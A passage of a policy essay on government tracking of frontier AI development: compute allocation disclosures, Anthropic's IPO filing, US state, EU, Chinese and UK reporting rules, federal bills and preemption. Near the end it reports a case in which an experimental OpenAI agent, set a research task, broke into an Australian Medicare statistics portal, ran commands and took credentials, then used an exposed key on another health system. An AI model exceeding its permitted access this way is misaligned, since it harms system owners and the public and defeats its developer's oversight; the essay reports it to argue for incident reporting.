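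In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how a company could keep such a record and publish a summary of it. They call for a compute allocation disclosure, a regular statement of how much of a company's computing power goes to customers, research and other uses. Their November 2026 proposal is part of the work of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development and also published Lifland's essay.

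The company would start by logging every job in a database. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). For a research job, the entry would also list the owner, the code, the datasets, the AI agent that launched the job (if one did) and any further jobs it started. For customer use, the entry would show the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used in training. The company would also keep the text of the exchange, unless the customer's agreement forbade it. Staff use would get a similar entry, with a link to any research jobs it led to. An auditor would need these links to check a figure like Anthropic's 26%.

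Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. The conversion rate affects research's share of the total. Suppose research uses 60,000 hours on a new chip and customers use 100,000 hours on H100s. If the company counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research accounts for 60% of the total, but if it counts each as two, the share falls to about 55%. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their rates.

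The company would then classify the work, using both AI and human reviewers. "Capabilities" research would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This would cover experiments with algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, training itself, and any internal use of models for these purposes. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle because it was broken, held in reserve or not yet in service.

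The developer would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects labelled as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with a higher chance for projects that used more compute. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities work had really gone to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If a fiftieth had, one sample would include such a project only 45% of the time, but five successive samples would do so 95% of the time. Detecting the mislabelling would still depend on honest descriptions and a reader who could recognise the problem. A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure, though who should choose the auditor is a separate question.

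Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that also feeds training | 2% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Customers account for 21% of this company's compute. That includes 2% for exchanges with customers that is listed separately because they also help improve the next model. Counting that 2%, 66% of the company's compute contributes to capabilities. Capabilities research gets 16 times as much compute as other research, which includes safety work with little effect on capabilities.

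If the company had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, it would have 33.6 million H100-hours every two weeks and would use about 21.5 million of them on capabilities research. According to the figures in the previous section, Meta needed about 27 million H100-hours for the whole training run of its largest Llama 3 model. The company could therefore use about four-fifths as much compute on research every two weeks without starting a run that a 10^26 threshold would cover.

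### Whether slowing AI development depends on these disclosures

These records are meant to support "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of more capable models, as well as to give a better picture of the industry. The proposal recommends that companies begin pacing, and Dean and Larsen's second example shows a company that has cut capabilities research to 20% of its compute and raised the share serving customers to 51%. Lifland claims, with medium confidence, that nearly every plan for pacing, other than switching the chips off, needs verified records of this kind.

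He reasons that any milder restriction allows some uses of compute and forbids others, so someone has to know what the chips are being used for. He thinks this also applies to rules that seem to be about something else, such as a law requiring a company to install certain safeguards before it trains a large model. The government would have to be able to confirm that the company isn't training one in the meantime. An auditor would have to check that the jobs in the records match their descriptions and that the records include all of the company's chips.

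He also argues against restricting only training runs. While a company waits for permission to train, its researchers can keep finding better methods and then apply them all at once when permission comes. The delay might end in a sudden jump in capability, and in the meantime someone could steal the unused methods. A cap on research compute (he gives 10% as an example) would also slow the research. To enforce it, an authority would need to know how the company divided its compute.

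This is convincing for caps on research and limits on internal use. It's weaker for training runs alone, since power use and data-centre records may be enough to find the largest ones. It hardly applies to a rule about public release, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. But a release rule doesn't stop a company from developing the model and using it internally, so Lifland could fairly reply that such a rule isn't pacing.

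Accurate records would matter most when companies had the most to gain from falsifying them. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then be under strong pressure to cheat. They estimate, though not from a trial, that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66% to 20%, but not a promised increase in other research from 4% to 8%. The main weakness is compute that the auditor never sees or that the company puts in the wrong category.

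### Anthropic's prospectus

Nobody publishes a full compute allocation disclosure yet, but investors recently received part of one. A company must publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks before it can sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier.

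Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion of that, or about 27%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The news site itself estimated that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which left at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it decides the split.

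Anthropic's 66% isn't comparable to the capabilities share in Dean and Larsen's example, although the numbers match. Anthropic's figure is in dollars and includes safety research and any unused chips that its research budget paid for. Outside readers can tell that Anthropic spends much more on developing and studying models than on serving customers, but not how much goes to safety or whether staff use of Claude accounts for a growing share of research spending.

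Dollars are also an unreliable measure of computing power, because the price of computing changes. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). But Rijo reports that $5.0 billion of this was for short-term capacity, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. If it cost twice as much, the $9.9 billion bought only as much computing as $7.4 billion would have at long-term prices. Recording GPU-hours instead would avoid this problem.

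The growth in the bill also shows why percentages alone can mislead. By Tom's Hardware's estimate, training, research and internal use cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. If the company had limited them to 20% of its compute bill a year later, they would still have cost about $1.8 billion. A company can reduce the share of its compute bill that goes to research while spending more on it, so a disclosure has to include the total bill as well.

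The prospectus has the advantage that a false statement in it can be very expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that underwrite the offering, who need to show that they took reasonable care to check the facts. Anthropic's filing lists 22 such banks. The offering could raise as much as $100 billion, according to Hindustan Times, and buyers who lose money because of a false statement can claim up to the offering price of their shares. By comparison, New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation.

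This pressure can lead companies to disclose facts that a tracking authority would want. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But securities law protects investors, so a false figure matters only if it would have been important to someone deciding whether to buy shares. Overstating the cost of serving customers by $1 billion would probably qualify, while reporting safety research as 6% of compute when it was 4% might not. The law also requires much less from companies that haven't sold shares to the public, and OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year.

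### Disputed categories, trade secrets and gaming

One objection to a compute allocation disclosure is that the line between safety research and capabilities research is unclear, which was also Casper and colleagues' problem with exempting safety work. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to do harm, but also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen admit they have no crisp definition, but argue that the exact line doesn't matter much as long as a company can't use the non-capabilities category for work that makes its models much more capable.

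One proposed solution is to count all mixed work as capabilities research. This makes capabilities research harder to disguise, but it creates a problem if the government also limits that research. A company under a cap would have to choose between a safety project that also improves its product and a project that only improves the product, and it would have a commercial reason to choose the second. The problem is smaller if the government only tracks the research. It could ask companies to report mixed work separately, so that readers who disagree about the definition could calculate their own totals.

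Companies would also object that the disclosure gives away commercial secrets. If a company published its figures every two weeks, competitors could infer a new training run from a sudden rise in research compute, and a supplier could infer from a fall in idle capacity that the company was desperate for chips. The 30 project descriptions might reveal what its researchers were working on.

Reporting to a government office under a duty of confidentiality would avoid most of this, and Lifland says publication is less necessary than verification. But a company considering a slowdown may want to see for itself that its competitors are slowing down too. Developers could publish quarterly figures in broad categories and give the government the details, which seems a reasonable compromise.

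Once a figure has consequences, companies will also try to improve the figure instead of what it measures. A company that wants to look responsible could move a team from one category to another without changing the team's work. Dean and Larsen accept that this can happen without an outright lie, and the remaining risks they list also include dishonest executives and staff who hide things from their managers. They think legal liability would help, because a chief executive who might have to answer for the figures would want company staff to check them first. They would have companies start by including the disclosure in the safety framework that California requires, then move it as soon as possible into financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties.

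### What the Institute for Progress would make public

The IFP recommends a different mixture of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh the costs, so they look for measures that would be worth having even if automated research never became dangerous. They want more openness about:

- the science behind general AI progress
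- how well AI can automate particular research tasks
- how far each company has gone in automating its own research
- how companies manage the risks of this, and what incidents they have had
- the documents that describe the values and principles a company trains its models to follow

They would leave the first three to voluntary publication, encouraged by employees and industry bodies. They point out that such publication was normal until recently. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training method in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how compute and data affect performance in 2022. They would have Congress require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents on model behaviour, and protect whistleblowers.

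On commercial secrets, Fist and colleagues think the leading companies in the US and China probably already know most of the general technical facts, so publishing them would not change who is ahead. They make an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign competitors lack, which may be better disclosed confidentially to the US government. They also argue that the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's interest in secrecy. They explicitly decline to recommend a legal mandate, although this argument would seem to support one.

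Voluntary publication takes little effort and gives a government no new power to misuse. But it produces figures like Anthropic's 26%, which the company chose, defined and rated for itself. A competitor that automated more of its research could publish nothing and attract less attention. This fits badly with one of the IFP's own criteria, that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies.

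Voluntary reporting also fits badly with the IFP's plan for what to do if automated research becomes dangerous. Fist and colleagues would have the government set thresholds in advance and give any company that passed one incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. To know whether a company had earned the incentives, officials would need to know how it divided its resources before and after. A voluntary report would be weak evidence of this, because the company's reward would depend on what it reported.

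## What governments require today, and who receives it

Companies still keep private most of what the previous section described. The laws now in force require developers to report safety incidents and their own risk assessments, but not how they divide their computing power or how much of their research is done by AI. In the US, these laws come from the states, while Congress has bills but has not enacted any so far. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three states' rules.

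| Regime | Who is covered | What the company provides, and when | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
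| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; serious incidents without undue delay; documents on request | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
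| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, and penalties under other laws |
| UK arrangement | Companies that agree to take part | Access to models, often before release | AI Security Institute | None |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Companies that agree to take part | Access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Federal agencies | None |
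| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for big spenders | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | Commerce Department | $1 million per violation per day |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Models that the Commerce Department would define | Access and test results before release, for a 30-day review | National Security Agency (NSA) | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

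### The state laws

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

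California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

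How a law defines an incident matters as much as its deadline. Suppose a developer loses control of a model on a Monday, someone gets hurt, and the danger then passes. California requires a report within 15 days, while New York requires one within 72 hours, which means by Thursday if the developer recognises the incident at once. A company subject to both laws will probably write one report and send it to both states on Thursday. If nobody gets hurt, California may receive no report, because it counts a loss of control as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company would still have to report to California if the model deceived it to get around safety controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

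California's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. A large developer can also be fined for not following its own published framework, which makes the framework legally enforceable in California. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the largest companies. The Tribune reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion for Anthropic, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The attorney general would have to find many separate violations before the fines alone changed such a company's plans.

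New York also requires companies to register, so the state will have a list of those it covers. Its reports go to the department that supervises banks and insurers, which has long experience examining companies that are reluctant to share their records. California's reports go to the office that coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and fires, through that office's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Neither agency was set up to regulate AI, and both will need technical staff who can tell serious reports from trivial ones.

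*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, traces both New York's framework and Illinois's SB 315 to SB 53.

None of this shows California how much compute a developer used. SB 53 uses training compute to decide who must report, but doesn't require companies to report the figure. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other factors, whether someone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The legislature would then have to change the law, which is slower than letting an agency move the threshold but makes it harder for a company to get the threshold raised through private lobbying.

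### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that threshold or the developer learns that it will. Because developers plan large runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including the training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

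A developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise to meet more specific deadlines, with a first report due within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

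Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a company with a turnover of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The EU's power over a company depends on the company wanting to sell there. The Act generally does not apply to a model that a developer uses only for its own research in San Francisco, because the developer has not placed it on the European market. California therefore requires more than the EU does on internal deployment, although its threshold is ten times higher and its fines are much smaller.

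### China and the United Kingdom

China's filing rules depend on who will use a service, not on how much compute went into the model. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a company needs a security assessment and an algorithm filing if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The filing goes to the Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet, and much of the assessment concerns whether the model produces forbidden political content. In practice, a company needs an accepted filing before a full public launch, so the system is closer to licensing than to tracking. The measures don't cover models that developers never offer to the public in mainland China, including the unreleased research models that a government tracking frontier progress would most want to know about.

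In the UK, the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests leading models by agreement with their developers, often before release. Its own technical staff can find things that a company's report would omit. But no statute requires developers to provide access, so a company can delay, limit or refuse it.

### The federal position after the November elections

The US federal government's arrangement is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to create a framework under which a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

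The same month, the government restricted Anthropic's newest models anyway. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the company suspend access to them. Informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. A company that could face such a suspension has a reason to volunteer information, but neither it nor the public can look up in advance which facts would lead to one.

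The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace much of this with written rules. Its July 22 text uses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years, and a "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs. A company must meet both tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but had no revenue would not count as large. It would have to report incidents, but not publish a safety framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use. That is a poor result for a bill concerned with unreleased models, and dropping the revenue test would fix it.

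The bill improves on SB 53 in other ways. A loss of control or a theft of model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The three-month schedule for internal-use summaries could change only if the Commerce Department agreed. Fines would accumulate daily, so a company that withheld a report for a month could owe about $30 million. Very large developers would also need continuing assessments by a licensed outside organisation.

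Large developers would have to register every year, and could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current registration. This requirement is weaker than licensing because the registration covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, and the text gives officials no power to reject a complete one. The registration also contains no compute figure, so the department would need another source for the most basic measure of progress.

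The department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If smaller models became capable of causing the catastrophes the bill defines, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Beyond tracking, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods. A company that defied the order could owe $10 million a day, and an individual who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Such an order would be the only legal way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground, which would make it much harder to improvise with export controls.

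The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, would let the government intervene earlier. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before its release or after a substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill would amount to licensing, except that the company could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

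Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes reporting duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act: safety frameworks, reports on new models and notices of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. The biggest difference is that to stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, DC that the model posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which gives regulators much more power to write detailed rules.

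None of these bills has become law, and they all lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump can still veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Representative Obernolte, its Republican co-author. The new version would expand incident reporting, change what happens to state laws, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. If it keeps those requirements, it would be the first of these proposals to make companies disclose something like the share of AI research done by AI.

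### Whether federal law should replace state law

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. A federal statute can set a minimum that states may exceed, or it can bar them from regulating the subject at all. Congress has tried the second option for AI several times. In July 2025, the Senate defeated one such attempt (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), a moratorium that would have covered almost any state law on AI models or systems. By comparison, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 displaced only state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services, the Institute for Law & AI notes.

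Later proposals were narrower and offered federal rules in return. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit but displaces state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate child safety, consumer protection and their own use of AI. The text forbids "new substantive obligations", and a court might have to decide whether that phrase covers duties SB 53 already imposes.

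Supporters of preemption argue that a model is the same product in every state, so a company should have one set of rules. Without a federal statute, the administration can only challenge state laws in court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption by Congress, points out that each lawsuit deals with a single law and requires proof that the law is unconstitutional. Another argument for preemption is democratic: California's legislature can in effect set terms for companies with customers all over the country, most of whom cannot vote in California.

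The cost argument is weak as long as the laws are similar. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing can afford to send a 72-hour report to three offices. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting. The argument would be much stronger if 20 states defined an incident differently, or if one state required a company to publish what another wanted kept secret. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that states and countries already disagree on key definitions and scope.

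The political argument for preemption is stronger. Some members of Congress won't vote for an AI safety law unless it also limits the states. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gives this reason for including preemption in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. On this view, supporters of regulation have to choose between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law. That argument was more plausible before the elections than it is now, and some conservatives also oppose preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

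Opponents worry about giving up existing state laws for a federal law that might be weaker. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it displaced so much state law. Anthropic took a similar position in June, when it published a policy framework that would leave states full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Its own draft bill, however, would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company said it would revise that part after criticism. Cimino says the revision will make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

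States also produce evidence that Congress can use. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before anyone knows which detailed rules would work. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check it. Congress can then see what the companies' reports contain and whether anyone acts on them. This is a good reason not to displace the law after one year, but others can learn from it only if California publishes enough. Some contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports, so they know the subject well but are not disinterested.

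The dispute is also about who should be able to act when a company does something dangerous. In a podcast for the non-profit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin accepts that Anthropic has good reason to fear a hostile federal executive with wide discretion. He thinks this favors leaving power with the states, because otherwise everything depends on one cabinet secretary. If Congress insists on a single federal process, he would let state attorneys general ask the federal court for an order too. The same reasoning applies to tracking. If only the Commerce Department receives incident reports, a secretary who finds them politically inconvenient can ignore them, and nobody else in government may know about them.

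The FRONTIER Act would partly deal with this by letting state attorneys general choose to receive the incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, and sue companies that break the federal reporting rules. A federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, so a federal government that wanted to protect a company could sue first and then pursue the case slowly. Still, states would keep access to the information even after losing the power to write their own rules.

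Trahan's reported rewrite would preempt only less stringent state laws. This seems the better arrangement, because companies would get a common minimum and states could add to it if the federal rule proved too weak. The rules would not be completely uniform, but Congress could preserve much of the uniformity by requiring every authority to accept the same form and use the same definitions, even where a state asks for an additional fact or sets an earlier deadline.

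### Which level of government should do the tracking

States can act faster than the federal government. SB 53 has been in force since January, while the federal proposals have yet to pass. After the elections, Democrats will fully control six more state governments. States can also try different rules. If companies file hasty reports under New York's 72-hour deadline and have to keep correcting them, but file better ones under California's 15-day deadline, other legislatures can take that into account.

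But states are poorly equipped to handle the most sensitive information. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, California's emergency office cannot trace the thieves through intercepted communications or compare the theft with classified reports of similar ones. Testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons may also require classified knowledge. Gottheimer similarly says that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Federal agencies also control chip exports, so they can combine a developer's reports with information about hardware. A national government therefore needs to receive the detailed technical reports, even if states keep their own laws.

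The EU can get information from American companies because they want European customers and its fines are large enough to matter to them. It could still do so if Congress replaced the state laws with a federal one and enforced it badly. This also applies to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. But a company that objects to a European demand can delay releasing its model there or not release it there at all, and the Commission has the least leverage over models that companies keep internal.

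A national law can't make a rival government open its laboratories. The United States can use its laws to learn what OpenAI and Anthropic are doing, but not what an unreleased Chinese model can do, and China's rules have the same limit. This matters most if governments want to slow development, since each would want evidence that the other was slowing down too. Only an international agreement could oblige them to exchange that evidence, and their figures would have to be comparable.

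## The argument for government tracking, premise by premise

California's law and the bills in Congress rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Frontier AI development can seriously harm people outside the company, sometimes before the company releases a model.
2. Developers hold the facts that anyone would need to judge the danger.
3. Developers will not reliably disclose enough of those facts unless someone requires it.
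4. A government that had the facts would make better decisions than one that did not.

If all four premises are true, governments should require developers to hand over the facts, but the premises don't settle how much to require. Someone could accept all four and still want only a short notice after an accident. The case for requiring regular reports on unreleased models depends on stronger versions of the first and last premises.

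### Harm to outsiders

The first premise used to depend mostly on forecasts. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, notes that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier now have documented cases. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission. The Hugging Face intrusion and the Australian case below both involved models that OpenAI had not released. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

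People who expect much worse point to what models could help someone do. In a 2025 exercise called the AI Legislation Stress Test, 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI companies assessed five threats to Australia. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) reports that they thought four of the five had at least a realistic probability of causing harm there within five years. They rated the use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons as "severe", meaning 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or $2 billion to $20 billion in economic damage, and 42% thought it would be worse. These ratings are judgements, and experts who agree to take part in an exercise about AI threats may be more worried than those who don't.

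Others expect AI to spread gradually enough for existing institutions to cope, with the medical regulator dealing with AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator with AI in aircraft. Australia's government took roughly this view in December 2025, when its National AI Plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed this because AI has so many uses, while AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared it to regulating drones with road rules. Fist and colleagues are somewhere in between. They think there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be.

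Tracking is worth having on both views, though for different reasons. Someone who expects severe harm wants early warning, so cares most about reports of unreleased models, dangerous capabilities and stolen weights. Someone who expects gradual change has less use for those reports, but relies on existing regulators to notice and fix problems. Regulators can't do that if nobody tells them how often AI agents break into other people's systems. A few years of honest reports with few serious incidents would also be the best evidence that the gradualists are right. The two sides have much more to disagree about when a rule would delay development, because the delay would be a serious loss if the severe risk never appeared.

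### The Medicare portal

The best-documented test of the second and third premises comes from Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

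An agent running on the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal normally gives researchers only totals. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password.

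In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology published on September 28, OpenAI admits that it handled its response badly. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the details. The model ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

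The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct who knew what:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, using an inbox for tips from the public | 83 |
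| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave a parliamentary inquiry much the same reason in October and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to report partial information early.

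### Who holds the facts

The case supports the second premise well. Services Australia owned the server and had a round-the-clock security centre, but nobody told the government about the breach for 83 days. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

Even after the email, ministers did not know everything the agents had done. When the government announced the breach in late September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agents' visits to three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key on one of those websites and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system.

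OpenAI didn't know about the break-in either, which is a problem for this premise. Its logs held a record of the break-in for 54 days, but by its own account it didn't know the record was there. It found the record because the Hugging Face intrusion in July led it to search billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. By October, it was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

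So developers hold the raw evidence, but may have to spend a lot to establish what happened. A law that only requires a company to report what it knows will miss whatever the company hasn't looked for. Comparisons between companies can also mislead if some search more thoroughly than others. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no case involving Australian government systems, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic's agents may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have searched more thoroughly. An outsider can't tell which, because nobody has required the two companies to search in the same way.

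The company also lacks some of the facts. OpenAI could not determine whether its agents should have been able to see all the Victorian data, because that depended on the agency's access policy. Deciding whether this was a breach required both OpenAI's knowledge of what the agents had done and the agency's knowledge of what they were allowed to do.

Existing public records do not fill the gap. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covers only tangible harm from systems already in use, so it leaves out near misses and anticipated risks. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can inspect a new aircraft technology thoroughly. They cite early drafts of the EU AI Act, which did not deal with general-purpose models at all, as an example of what happens when lawmakers lack this kind of knowledge.

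### What a reporting duty would have changed

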